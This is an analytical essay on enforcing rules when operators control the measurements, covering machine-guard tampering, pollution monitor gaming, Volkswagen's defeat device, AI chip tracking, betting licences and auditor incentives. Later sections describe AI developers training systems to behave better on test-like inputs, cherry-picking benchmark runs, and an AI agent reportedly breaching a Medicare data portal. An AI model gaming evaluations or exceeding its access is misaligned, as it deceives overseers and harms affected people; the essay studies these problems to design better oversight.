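Some of these workers had little choice. When someone had defeated a safeguard to run automatic production or set up the machine, about 30–40% of the machines offered no safe way to do the work with the safeguard on. Most of the machines (58%) dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment does not explain this. About half had a CE mark, the maker's declaration that the machine met European safety rules.

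Defeating a safeguard took about 12 minutes on average, and about three-quarters of cases needed no special effort, such as making or buying a tool. Suppose a safeguard adds 30 seconds to a task that a worker does 40 times a day. Disabling it saves 20 minutes a day, so the worker recovers the 12 minutes before the end of the first shift. In nine cases out of ten, the worker could restore the safeguard quickly, for example when an inspector arrived. But when workers had defeated a safeguard for a particular job, they left it that way for automatic production in 69% of cases.

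The workers were risking their own hands, but they saw less danger than the inspectors did. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), workers rated the added danger at 2.5 on average, and inspectors rated it at 4.2. Someone who has used a machine without its guard a thousand times and never been hurt may well conclude that it's safe. There had been 27 accidents and 13 near misses on the 202 machines, though tampering may not have caused all of them.

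Other people had similar incentives. Employers tolerated tampering in almost 60% of the cases and expected it of their workers in about 14%. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown the customer how to tamper. A rule that punished only the worker would have missed most of the people who gained from tampering.

### What later surveys found

Between 2020 and 2022 the insurers' research institute, IFA, asked 839 people across all industries about defeated safeguards. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated on average that 27.2% of machines had a defeated safeguard, 10% permanently and 17.2% temporarily. This figure is not directly comparable with the 37% from the first survey, which asked about devices in metalworking rather than machines in general. The later survey also recruited people through trade fairs, magazines and social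 media, so respondents may have had a particular interest in the subject. For wood and metal firms, the English version gives 39.6%, but the German original, DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, gives 29.6%.

Of the respondents, 57% thought people defeated safeguards on fewer machines than ten years earlier, and 19% thought they did so on more. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) cites an older Swiss survey that found defeated safeguards in half of 300 companies.

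In the German survey, about 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, such as a door that stops the machine when it opens. Only 15% said the same of light barriers, pressure-sensitive mats and similar devices, which generally get in the way less. The tasks they named most often were finding and clearing faults (63%), setting up (52%) and repairs (51%), which usually require a close view of moving parts.

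Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard. In firms where managers tolerated tampering, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 23% in other firms. About 37% of the tolerant firms had had an accident from a defeated safeguard, compared with 18% of the others. These differences don't prove that tolerance causes tampering, because badly designed machines could cause both. If a machine cannot be set up with the guard closed, a manager may have to choose between tolerating tampering and stopping production.

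### Designing for the motive

The international standard ISO 14119 covers interlocks, devices that prevent a machine from running dangerously while a guard is open. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) defines defeating an interlock as a "reasonably foreseeable action" that leaves the machine without its necessary protection or used in a way its designer did not intend. The action may be done by hand or with readily available objects such as keys, coins and adhesive tape. Under this definition, designers should anticipate tampering, though a factory might treat it as a worker's misconduct.

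The standard therefore calls for the designer to assess the motive for defeating a protective device, using the IFA method described in *A new app* (IFA, 2018). The assessor lists every task on the machine, including cleaning and repair, and every operating mode. For each task and each protective device, the assessor asks whether the mode permits the task and whether a worker can do it without defeating the device. If either answer is no, the machine is unsafe, regardless of the rest of the assessment. If both are yes, the assessor looks for anything a worker would gain by defeating the device, such as speed or a better view, and ranks the incentive. Even a very small gain counts as an incentive.

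Take a milling machine that runs only with its door closed. To set up a new job, a worker has to watch the tool approach the workpiece from a few centimetres away, and the window in the door is too small for that. A simplified assessment might look like this:

| Task | Does the mode permit it? | Possible with the interlock working? | Gain from defeating it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making parts | Yes | Yes | Slightly faster loading | Small incentive |
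| Clearing a jam | Yes | Yes | Avoids a long restart | Large incentive |
| Setting up a new job | No | No | Makes the job possible | Unsafe machine |

A stronger lock on the door would leave the last row unchanged, and the factory would still need to set up the machine. The designer could instead add a setting-up mode in which the machine moves with the door open, but only slowly and only while the worker holds down a button. Both answers in the last row then become yes. The DGUV guide warns that the designer must make extra modes hard or impossible to misuse in normal production. If the new mode ran at full speed, workers could make parts with the door open all day. The jam needs a different remedy, such as letting the machine resume where it stopped so that opening the door wastes less time and material.

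The designer first reduces the motive for tampering, and only then makes tampering harder and easier to detect. KAN's *Machine safety* (2012), an article by Ralf Apfeld for the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, gives the order as prevention, obstruction and detection. Obstruction includes switches that respond only to a matching coded part. The machine's controls can detect tampering by checking whether the signals make sense. If a worker has to open the door to load each part, and the machine has made 200 parts without a signal that the door opened, something is wrong with the door or its switch.

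Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle how well this works, with some factories getting redesigned machines and others getting only stronger locks. Canadian researchers had five safety practitioners apply a related tool to 18 machines in four Quebec plants. The practitioners gave it a satisfaction score of 82%, which shows that they found it useful but isn't evidence that it predicts or reduces tampering.

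Still, the workers' reasons, the tasks involved and the difference between doors and light barriers all support the conclusion that workers leave a guard in place when working with it is no harder than working without it. In the earlier compliance condition, (*p* − *q*)*F* ≥ *b*, a well-designed guard reduces *b*, the gain from the violation, and if *b* is zero, the regulator has very little to deter.

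Redesign works for machine guards because nobody wants the injury that a guard prevents. The worker wants to see the tool or finish sooner, and a better design can usually allow that. Redesign is much harder when the control exists to block what the operator wants. A smuggler, for example, will object to a device that reports where the goods are, however it is designed.

### Limits and reports built into AI chips

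Frontier developers train their models on large numbers of specialised chips, which come from a small number of companies. This makes the chip an attractive place to put a control. The main proposals ask quite different things of it:

| Proposal | What the chip would do | If its owner does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Answer signals that show roughly where it is | It keeps running, and someone has to follow up the silence |
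| Training record | Save occasional snapshots of the model in training | It keeps running, and inspectors can compare the record with the developer's account |
| Operating licence | Run at full power only with a current licence | It slows down or stops when the licence expires |

Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed the training record in 2023 as a way to check that large training runs follow rules. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers discussed operating licences in a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security. Only the licence would take the choice away from the operator. The location check and the training record would make it harder for the operator to lie, but someone else would still have to act on the information.

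Location checks are the most developed. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip that close to a server in Singapore is not in mainland China. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, so a late reply does not prove smuggling. The chip must also sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which identifies the chip that answered. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

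The US Chip Security Act would require checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). It was not yet law by 8 December, but the House's annual defence bill included it and Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

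Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version of the bill, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". A feature of the chip or its software would qualify, but so would periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department decides which to require, so it could choose audits alone, and then the law would not put any device in the chip. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, rightly objects that "periodic" visits need not be random, so a buyer might have time to prepare for them.

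The bill also does not require limits on what a chip can do. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page from an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause saying the law may not be read as requiring features that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would let someone disable the chip remotely, and geofencing would stop it working outside a permitted area. The group describes this as a ban on such features, but the quoted clause does not stop a manufacturer from adding them.

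The requirement applies only to chips sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. It would give the US government some information about buyers and resellers abroad, but none about how an American frontier developer trains a model in Texas. Training records and operating licences could cover that developer, but they are still largely research proposals, and the bill would not require either.

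### Who would hold the keys

According to CAIS Action Fund, the bill would require companies to prove where their chips are, and the government would not track the chips itself. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia already began requiring this of some cloud companies outside the United States in November 2026, using its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia therefore both sells the chips and keeps the evidence of where they went.

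A seller has little incentive to look for sales it would rather not know about. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Both statements appear in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), an article on the company's export business. Huang may have learned more in between, but until then Nvidia had profited from not asking about smuggling.

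Nvidia's own software also makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible in general. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The association also speaks for companies whose products may be harder to adapt.

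Nvidia publicly objects on security grounds: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Opponents quoted by NBC News also warn that costly and unproven features could undermine global trust in American chips. These objections seem fairly weak against a simple location check, because the chip does not have to reveal what it is computing or obey an order to stop. They are much stronger against an operating licence, because anyone who held or stole the signing key could shut down data centres across the world, including those that serve hospitals and banks. A foreign government might reasonably refuse to buy chips on those terms. Requiring two institutions to sign each licence would make abuse harder, but either could then block a renewal.

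The factory evidence also suggests which buyers would accept these devices. A location check is so small a burden on an honest data centre that its staff have little reason to interfere with it. Some secure sites have no internet connection and could not answer the signals, which is one argument for allowing audits instead. A smuggler has a strong reason to interfere, and keeps the chip in a private building with plenty of time to work on it. The designer can then only make tampering harder and try to detect it. Software can also be written to give false reports, as carmakers showed when they used it to cheat emissions tests.

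Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a limit on computing power built permanently into a chip could be too loose within a few years. If someone can update the limit remotely, the developer has to trust that person not to abuse this control, and the public has to trust that person not to relax the limit when the developer asks.

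## How can a rule work when only the operator knows the facts?

A safety rule usually depends on a measurement, and the operator often owns the instrument, decides when it runs, or reports the result. To get a better figure, the operator can behave well only while the instrument is running, switch it off at bad moments, make it read low, or publish only the flattering results. A remedy for one of these tricks may not prevent the others. Much of the best evidence of them comes from studies of air pollution, because satellites give researchers a second reading that the operator does not control.

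### Monitors on a known schedule

The Clean Air Act requires US counties to keep fine particles in the air below national limits. In a county that exceeds the limits, new factories must install the cleanest available technology whatever it costs, and the federal government can block highway projects. State and local agencies want to avoid these penalties, and they also run the monitors. Many monitors draw air through a filter that a technician must collect, so measuring every day costs about twice as much as measuring every sixth day. For decades the EPA let many sites measure only every sixth day and published the dates in advance.

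Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare pollution on the monitored day with pollution on the other five. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much airborne particles dim the sunlight, whether or not the ground monitor is running. In the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites, pollution between 2001 and 2013 averaged 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. It stayed level through those five days and dipped only on the monitored one.

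Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle, so the schedule is the likely cause. Zou found no such dip around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the same calendar but tracked pollutants with no legal limit. The most convincing check uses 490 monitoring sites that closed. The gap was about 2.1% while they operated and disappeared after they closed, because pollution rose on the days when the monitor would have been running.

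The gap averaged only 1.6%, but it exceeded 7% when a county's pollution had been above the annual limit the month before, and it was close to zero when the air had been clean. Factories don't usually see last month's readings, but local governments do. Governments also issue warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy, and they were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. That increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so it can't fully explain the gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many makers of wood products, which often run below full capacity and can move production between days.

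The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), which uses newer data, also found higher pollution on unmonitored days. Between 2014 and 2020, pollution was about 9% higher on those days at sites that measured every third day, but the result for sites that measured every sixth day was inconclusive. Zou had found a clear gap at the sites that measured every sixth day and no significant gap at the others. The two studies covered different periods and used different measurements. The inspectors compared the monitors with estimates based partly on the monitors' own readings, so their check was less independent than Zou's. They also stress that their results don't show malicious behaviour at any particular site.

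On the inspectors' advice, EPA agreed to give the schedule only to state, local and tribal agencies and their laboratories. This makes evasion harder for factories, but the local governments that Zou's evidence points to still get the dates.

Random dates would be a stronger remedy. Suppose an operator gains $10,000 from a day of extra pollution and pays a fine if a monitor is running. If the monitor runs on one day in six, chosen at random, a fine of $60,000 is enough to deter pollution every day. If the operator knows the dates, no fine can deter pollution on the other five days, because there is no chance of detection. Random visits take more of technicians' time, which is why EPA chose a regular cycle. Measuring every day also solves the problem, and the share of sites that measure only on some days fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023.

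A continuous monitor can help an evader who sees its readings soon enough to react. The Texas environmental regulator gave a company data from a nearby monitor every five minutes. According to a news report cited by the EPA Office of Inspector General, the company allegedly used the data to change its emissions so that the monitor detected less of them. Oklahoma gave another of the company's plants the same access, then withdrew it after a complaint.

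### Tests that a product can recognise

Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect an emissions test without advance notice. Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed pattern of speeds. The company's software checked for signs of the test, such as wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still. When it detected a test, it ran the pollution controls in full. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had sold about 11 million cars with this kind of software by the time the EPA publicly accused it in September 2015.

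The laboratory readings were accurate, so measuring more carefully in the laboratory would not have exposed the fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. If a product can detect when it is being tested, an inspector has to make the test look like normal use or measure normal use itself.

### Making silence costly

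A simpler option for an operator that controls the monitor is to turn it off. In September 2013 officials closed two lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, and traffic backed up for days. An air-quality monitor on the roof of a firehouse in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA investigated and attributed the gap to a malfunction.

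Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether that monitor tended to be off when officials expected bad air, which they inferred from the city's pollution alerts. Over seven years and 21 alerts, the monitor produced data on about 88% of scheduled days, but that rate fell by 28 percentage points on the day of an alert. They applied the same test to 1,359 monitors across the country and found clusters of suspicious ones in 14 metropolitan areas. A monitor was more likely to be suspicious if its county was already in breach of the limits.

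EPA staff offered the researchers an innocent explanation: agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for a pollution episode. Mu and colleagues reply that such maintenance would have made the monitors miss the peaks they were being prepared for. Whatever the reason for the shutdowns, the rules give agencies an incentive to turn monitors off. An agency can usually miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings in each three-month period, and EPA ignores the missing days, which amounts to assuming that the air was no worse on those days than on the others. Auditors can check few of the excuses for missing readings. When EPA audited the San Francisco Bay Area's agency in 2024, it looked closely at about 20 data points, while the agency would have submitted some 446,000 over three years for fine particles alone.

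US power plants face a very different rule for the monitors in their own chimneys. Plants must hold an allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emit, and they report their emissions for every hour they operate. If an hour's reading is missing or invalid, the plant has to fill the gap with a substitute. The substitute depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's availability, the share of recent operating hours with valid data. The tiers for sulphur dioxide come from eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*:

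| Availability | Length of gap | Concentration the plant must report |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
| 90% to just under 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hour before and the hour after |
| 90% to just under 95% | Over 8 hours | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
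| 80% to just under 90% | Any | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours |
| Under 80% | Any | Maximum potential concentration for the plant |

The same availability thresholds apply to nitrogen oxides and the flow of gas up the chimney, but the plant generally looks back over 2,160 valid hours, usually hours when its output was similar. A plant that can show its scrubbers were working properly during the gap may use a less severe figure in the two lowest tiers. A plant that burns several fuels may calculate the substitutes separately for each.

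Suppose a plant without scrubbers emits sulphur dioxide at a steady 400 parts per million, which for a plant of its size is 2 tons an hour. Its monitor fails for 20 hours, during which the plant emits 40 tons. The plant's 95th-percentile reading is 500 parts per million, its highest recent reading is 600 and its maximum potential concentration is 1,000.

| Availability | Concentration reported | Tons reported for the gap | Extra allowances needed |
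|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 400 | 40 | 0 |
| 92% | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| 85% | 600 | 60 | 20 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 100 | 60 |

For the same failure, a plant with a reliable monitor loses no allowances, while a plant with an unreliable one loses 60. A plant loses more as gaps in its monitoring data accumulate. EPA does not have to prove, or even suspect, that anyone switched the monitor off on purpose.

EPA (2021) counted 181 million operating hours across pollutants and other measurements from 2015 to 2019, and plants had measured 99.4% of them. The agency credits the incentive, since a plant that has to buy allowances does not want to overstate its emissions. That is plausible but unproven, because no comparable group of plants ran the same equipment without the rule. The incentive also depends on the price of allowances. The 60 extra allowances would cost $12,000 at $200 each but only $60 at $1 each,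 and allowances from the original acid-rain programme have sold for less than $1 for much of the past decade.

A plant can also exploit the first tier. Suppose the plant with 96% availability knows it will burn dirtier coal for 20 hours and emit 1,000 parts per million. If the monitor is off during those hours and the readings before and after are normal, the plant reports 40 tons instead of 100. Availability covers roughly the last year of operation, so a plant that runs continuously could lose 438 hours of readings a year and stay at 95%. Switching off a monitor for this purpose would be illegal, but the plant could do it. Regulators could limit this by using the higher percentile for short gaps too, but that would also charge honest plants for ordinary breakdowns.

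In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a general argument for treating silence as bad news. Suppose firms' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each firm can either prove its score or say nothing. If customers assume that a silent firm scores 50, the average, then every firm above 50 does better by proving its score. The firms that remain silent now average 25, so those above 25 prove theirs as well. This continues until only the very worst firms have nothing to gain by proving their scores. The argument assumes that firms cannot fake the proof and that customers know each firm has a score to reveal. The power-plant rule writes the pessimistic assumption into the accounts, so it doesn't depend on anyone working out what silence means.

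### Monitors that run but read low

A monitor that is running but reads low leaves no gap in the data for substitute values to fill. The power-plant rules address this with separate quality checks. If a monitor fails or misses a check, its data no longer count as valid and substitute values replace them. This still depends on someone carrying out the checks honestly.

China provides the best-known evidence on what happens when a central government stops relying on local officials to report readings. City environmental bureaux used to collect pollution data and send them to the central government, which did not validate them. City leaders' chances of promotion depended partly on the results. From 2012 the central government connected the monitoring stations to a network that sends it readings in real time and triggers an alert when neighbouring stations disagree. For the larger particles known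 as PM10, the measuring equipment and method stayed the same.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compares reported pollution just before and just after the exact date on which each of 123 cities, with 654 stations in total, joined a monitoring network. Joining the network should not suddenly change actual pollution, so a jump in the readings on that date suggests that the earlier ones were too low.

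Reported PM10 rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre. This is 35% of the average after automation, and a larger percentage of the lower figures that cities had reported before. Satellite readings did not change. In a comparison with cities that had not yet automated, reported pollution was still at least 24% higher up to a year later.

The jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in the cities that waited for their deadline. Cities that joined earlier could choose when to do so, and one with something to hide might have picked a time of year when pollution was falling. The new system also required more hours of data for each daily average, but Greenstone and colleagues found that this change alone could not have produced the jump. Nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6% and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change, which fits the theory that officials were responding to incentives, because PM10 nearly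 always determined a city's official score.

Only 33 of the 74 cities with enough data for separate estimates showed a statistically significant jump. Under-reporting was more common in poorer cities and in those where the air was actually worse, so the places that most needed accurate readings had the least reliable ones.

Automation made it hard to alter a reading after the instrument had produced it, so some officials manipulated the air that the instrument sampled. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes cities that sprayed water near the sensors to clear the air around them. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low. The network then transmitted the false readings, unaltered, to the capital in real time.

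In 2016 China's central government handed the pollution monitoring stations to six private companies that it chose and paid directly. Cities responded by giving their assigned company other business. After these contracts, reported pollution fell while satellite readings stayed the same. Outside auditors can face the same temptation to misreport. For a regulator that relies on an instrument, securing the data link doesn't stop the operator from manipulating data before it is sent. The regulator also needs a second measurement that the operator can't alter, such as the satellite readings in China.

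### A licence that works like a bet

The AI licences that Singh and colleagues propose make a company bet on its own system, which the regulator can only test from outside. One version of the mechanism fits a requirement that a system handle more than 90% of dangerous requests safely. With illustrative figures, it works like this:

1. The company pays a $10 million fee and receives a licence that is initially worth $10 million. The licence sets the most it can earn from selling the system.
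2. Before each test, the company decides how much of the licence's value to risk.
3. The regulator sends a randomly chosen request. With a medium-sized bet, a safe response raises the licence's value by 5% and an unsafe one cuts it by 45%.
4. After 100 tests the company keeps whatever the licence is worth, up to a cap of $100 million.

These odds are exactly fair for a system that is safe 90% of the time. Nine times out of ten it gains 5%, and one time in ten it loses 45%, so on average it neither gains nor loses. A system that is safe 97% of the time gains 3.5% per test on average, and one that is safe 85% of the time loses 2.5%. In general, if *p* is the system's true rate of safe responses and λ is the size of the bet (0.5 in this example), the average change per test is

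λ(*p* − 0.9).

No bet gives a company an expected profit if *p* is 90% or less, so the company with the 85% system can't expect one however much it bets on each test. With the medium bet, it would pay $10 million and expect to end up with a licence worth about $0.8 million. The company with the 97% system expects about $89 million. The unsafe company therefore prefers to stay out, based on its own private information. The regulator doesn't need to ask how safe the system is, because each company's choice reveals it, much as in the honest-reporting schemes of the revelation principle.

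The regulator's sample of 100 tests can still mislead. About 1% of the time, the 97% system scores badly enough to lose money, and about 1% of the time, the 85% system makes a profit by luck. The incentives still work because the companies decide before anyone has seen the results.

Singh and colleagues also tested a related version on image classifiers trained to tell land birds from water birds. In the training photographs, 95% of the water birds appeared against water, so a carelessly trained model could do well by relying on the background. The entry fee was 15 and the licence was capped at 250. The licence of a model trained to rely less on the background grew to the cap, while the carelessly trained model's licence never recovered the fee. Most of the difference came from hard cases, such as water birds on land. This shows that the arithmetic works on real test data, but models stood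 in for both companies in a simulation, so the result is not evidence of how a firm would respond.

Their main theorem shows that licences can sort companies perfectly if and only if the set of failing test distributions is convex and closed. The set is convex if any random mixture of failing systems also fails, which was not true of the two models in the earlier example. It is closed if it includes its own boundary. A requirement of "more than 90%" makes the set closed because a system at exactly 90% fails, but "at least 90%" does not, because no licence can reward a system at exactly 90% while giving nothing to systems arbitrarily close below it.

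The theorem assumes that a company knows how safe its system is and cares only about its average earnings from the licence. A company that bets nothing gets exactly its fee back, and the model assumes that it then stays out. But a company that wanted users, data or a lead over its rivals might enter anyway. A regulator could discourage this by keeping part of the fee, though a determined company might pay that too. The model also treats each company separately, so it leaves out the competitive pressure that can make a company accept a loss.

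The regulator also has to be able to stop anyone from selling without a licence. The test results have to represent the system that customers will use, and Volkswagen's software prevented that. A developer could submit one version and release another, or train the system to behave better on anything that looks like a test. The mechanism would then reward the developer for a system that is unsafe in use.

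Rare disasters are another difficulty. Suppose the regulator can tolerate one catastrophic response in a million but not one in 10,000. In 100 tests, a system with either rate would almost certainly produce none. The bet could still favour the safer system, but by far too little to support an industry.

### Choosing which results to publish

Developers of AI models currently publish many of their own test results, and they usually decide which ones. One well-documented case involves LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised a high LMArena score for one of them. As the announcement mentioned, the score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download was different, and it ranked far lower when LMArena tested it.

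Later that month *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper by researchers at Cohere and several universities, reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the release. LMArena disputed parts of the paper's analysis, but choosing the highest of many noisy scores does inflate the result. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good and chance moves each score up or down, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the 27 will then score about 20 points above its true level on average. A developer that publishes only that score gives readers an inflated impression, even though it reports the score truthfully. If the variants differ in quality, part of the improvement is real, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

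Private rehearsals would also make the betting licence ineffective. The company with the 85% system has about a 1.2% chance of making a profit in one run of 100 tests. If it could privately do 100 such runs of the regulator's tests and submit the best one, its chance of making a profit would be about 71%. The fee deters the company only if it pays before it sees the results, and pays again for every new attempt.

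The power-plant rule suggests a remedy for selective publication. A regulator could name the tests in advance and require the developer to register every run. If a result were missing, the regulator would record the worst plausible score in its place. A developer with nine good results would then do worse by leaving out the tenth than by publishing it, unless the tenth was about as bad as the score recorded in its place. The developer could still practise on tests it had seen before, so the regulator would also need new questions and a way to confirm that the system it tested is the one on sale.

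### Incidents that nobody reports in time

Outsiders expect a company's test results, but they may not know when there is an accident to report. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received no notice until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

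The dates don't establish why it took so long. A company may need weeks to discover a breach and work out what its agent did, and it may also prefer to delay bad news. Because it relied on self-reporting, the government could not tell these explanations apart. It could not even know there was a delay, since silence looked the same as a summer without incidents. A duty to report an incident within, say, 72 hours of discovery would have helped only if someone could establish the date of discovery, and the operator holds most of the evidence on that.

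Regulators could make missing reports noticeable by requiring reports on a regular schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. For example, a developer might have to file a weekly log of the outside systems its agents had entered, and the agents might lose internet access if the log didn't arrive. The developer would then bear the consequences of a missing report, as power plants do under the substitution rule. A developer could still file a false log, just as a running monitor can read low, but the portal's own access records could expose it if someone compared the two.

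## Who should choose and pay the auditor?

A developer's log of what its agents did is useful only if someone checks it. The checker is often a third-party auditor, a private body that is neither the operator nor the state. Such auditors check company accounts, food factories, timber and carbon offsets. In most of these markets, the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor.

Take an auditor with ten clients, each worth $100,000 in future profit, which discovers that one of them is breaking the rules. If it reports this, there is a 60% chance that the client will hire someone else, so honesty costs $60,000 on average. If it keeps quiet and the regulator finds out, it loses its licence and all ten clients, worth $1 million. Keeping quiet therefore pays unless the regulator catches at least 6% of false reports. If an honest report loses the client with probability *s* and the auditor has *N*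 clients of equal value, the detection probability has to be at least

*s*/*N*.

Higher fees do not make honesty more profitable while the client can still fire the auditor, because they raise what the auditor would lose with the client and with its licence in the same proportion. An auditor with few clients has the weakest incentive to report honestly. If it had two clients instead of ten, the regulator would have to catch 30% of false reports to make honesty more profitable.

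Competition usually pushes auditors to give clients what they want, and a polluting firm wants a clean report. Having more auditors to choose from makes it easier for the firm to switch, which raises *s*. Competition also lowers fees, perhaps below the cost of doing the work properly, and then only auditors who skip the measurements stay in business.

Competition among auditors can do harm even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each one independently has a 20% chance of missing a violation. A firm that hires one auditor escapes 20% of the time. If it can hire five and file only the most favourable report, it escapes 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

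Reputation gives an auditor a reason to be strict, because a certificate from an auditor known to be lenient is worth little. But this works only if the people who rely on the certificate can tell when it was wrong. They soon find out if a restaurant inspector missed rats, but an auditor who assesses the risk of rare disasters can be wrong for years without anyone noticing.

Credit ratings show the problem in a market where many readers are experts. A company that issues a bond usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its team closer to the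 customers. Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied competition between agencies and found that as a third large agency, Fitch, gained market share, its two bigger rivals gave higher ratings that predicted default less well.

In 2008 the big credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their work upfront. This means an agency gets paid even if the issuer dislikes the result, but the issuer still chooses which agency to hire next time.

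### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on a different arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed who chose and paid the auditors of industrial plants (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). In 1996, a court had required yearly audits of the plants with the most potential to pollute. Each plant hired a certified auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and send a report to the state regulator.

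The scheme already had safeguards. An audit team could take at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years running, and teams had to renew their certificates every two years. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But it thought the reports useless and barely read them, and hardly anyone checked them, so inaccurate reports were very unlikely to be caught. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200–300, less than the cost of taking the readings at most plants. The industry went to court to abolish the audits, partly on the ground that the regulator never followed them up.

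All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the experiment, which covered 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked about half at random (233 plants) for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
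3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Everyone knew the 20% figure, but these backchecks were unannounced.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the same agencies backchecked a random sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare both groups' reports with an independent reading.

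Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many reports clustered just below that limit. An auditor inventing a figure has reason to choose one there, since a very low reading from a dirty plant might attract attention. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors' readings were still somewhat low on average, but the change closed 50% to 70% of the gap with the backchecks.

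Some auditors worked in both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully on the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. If readings followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, including closure and cutting off water and electricity, for plants far above the limit.

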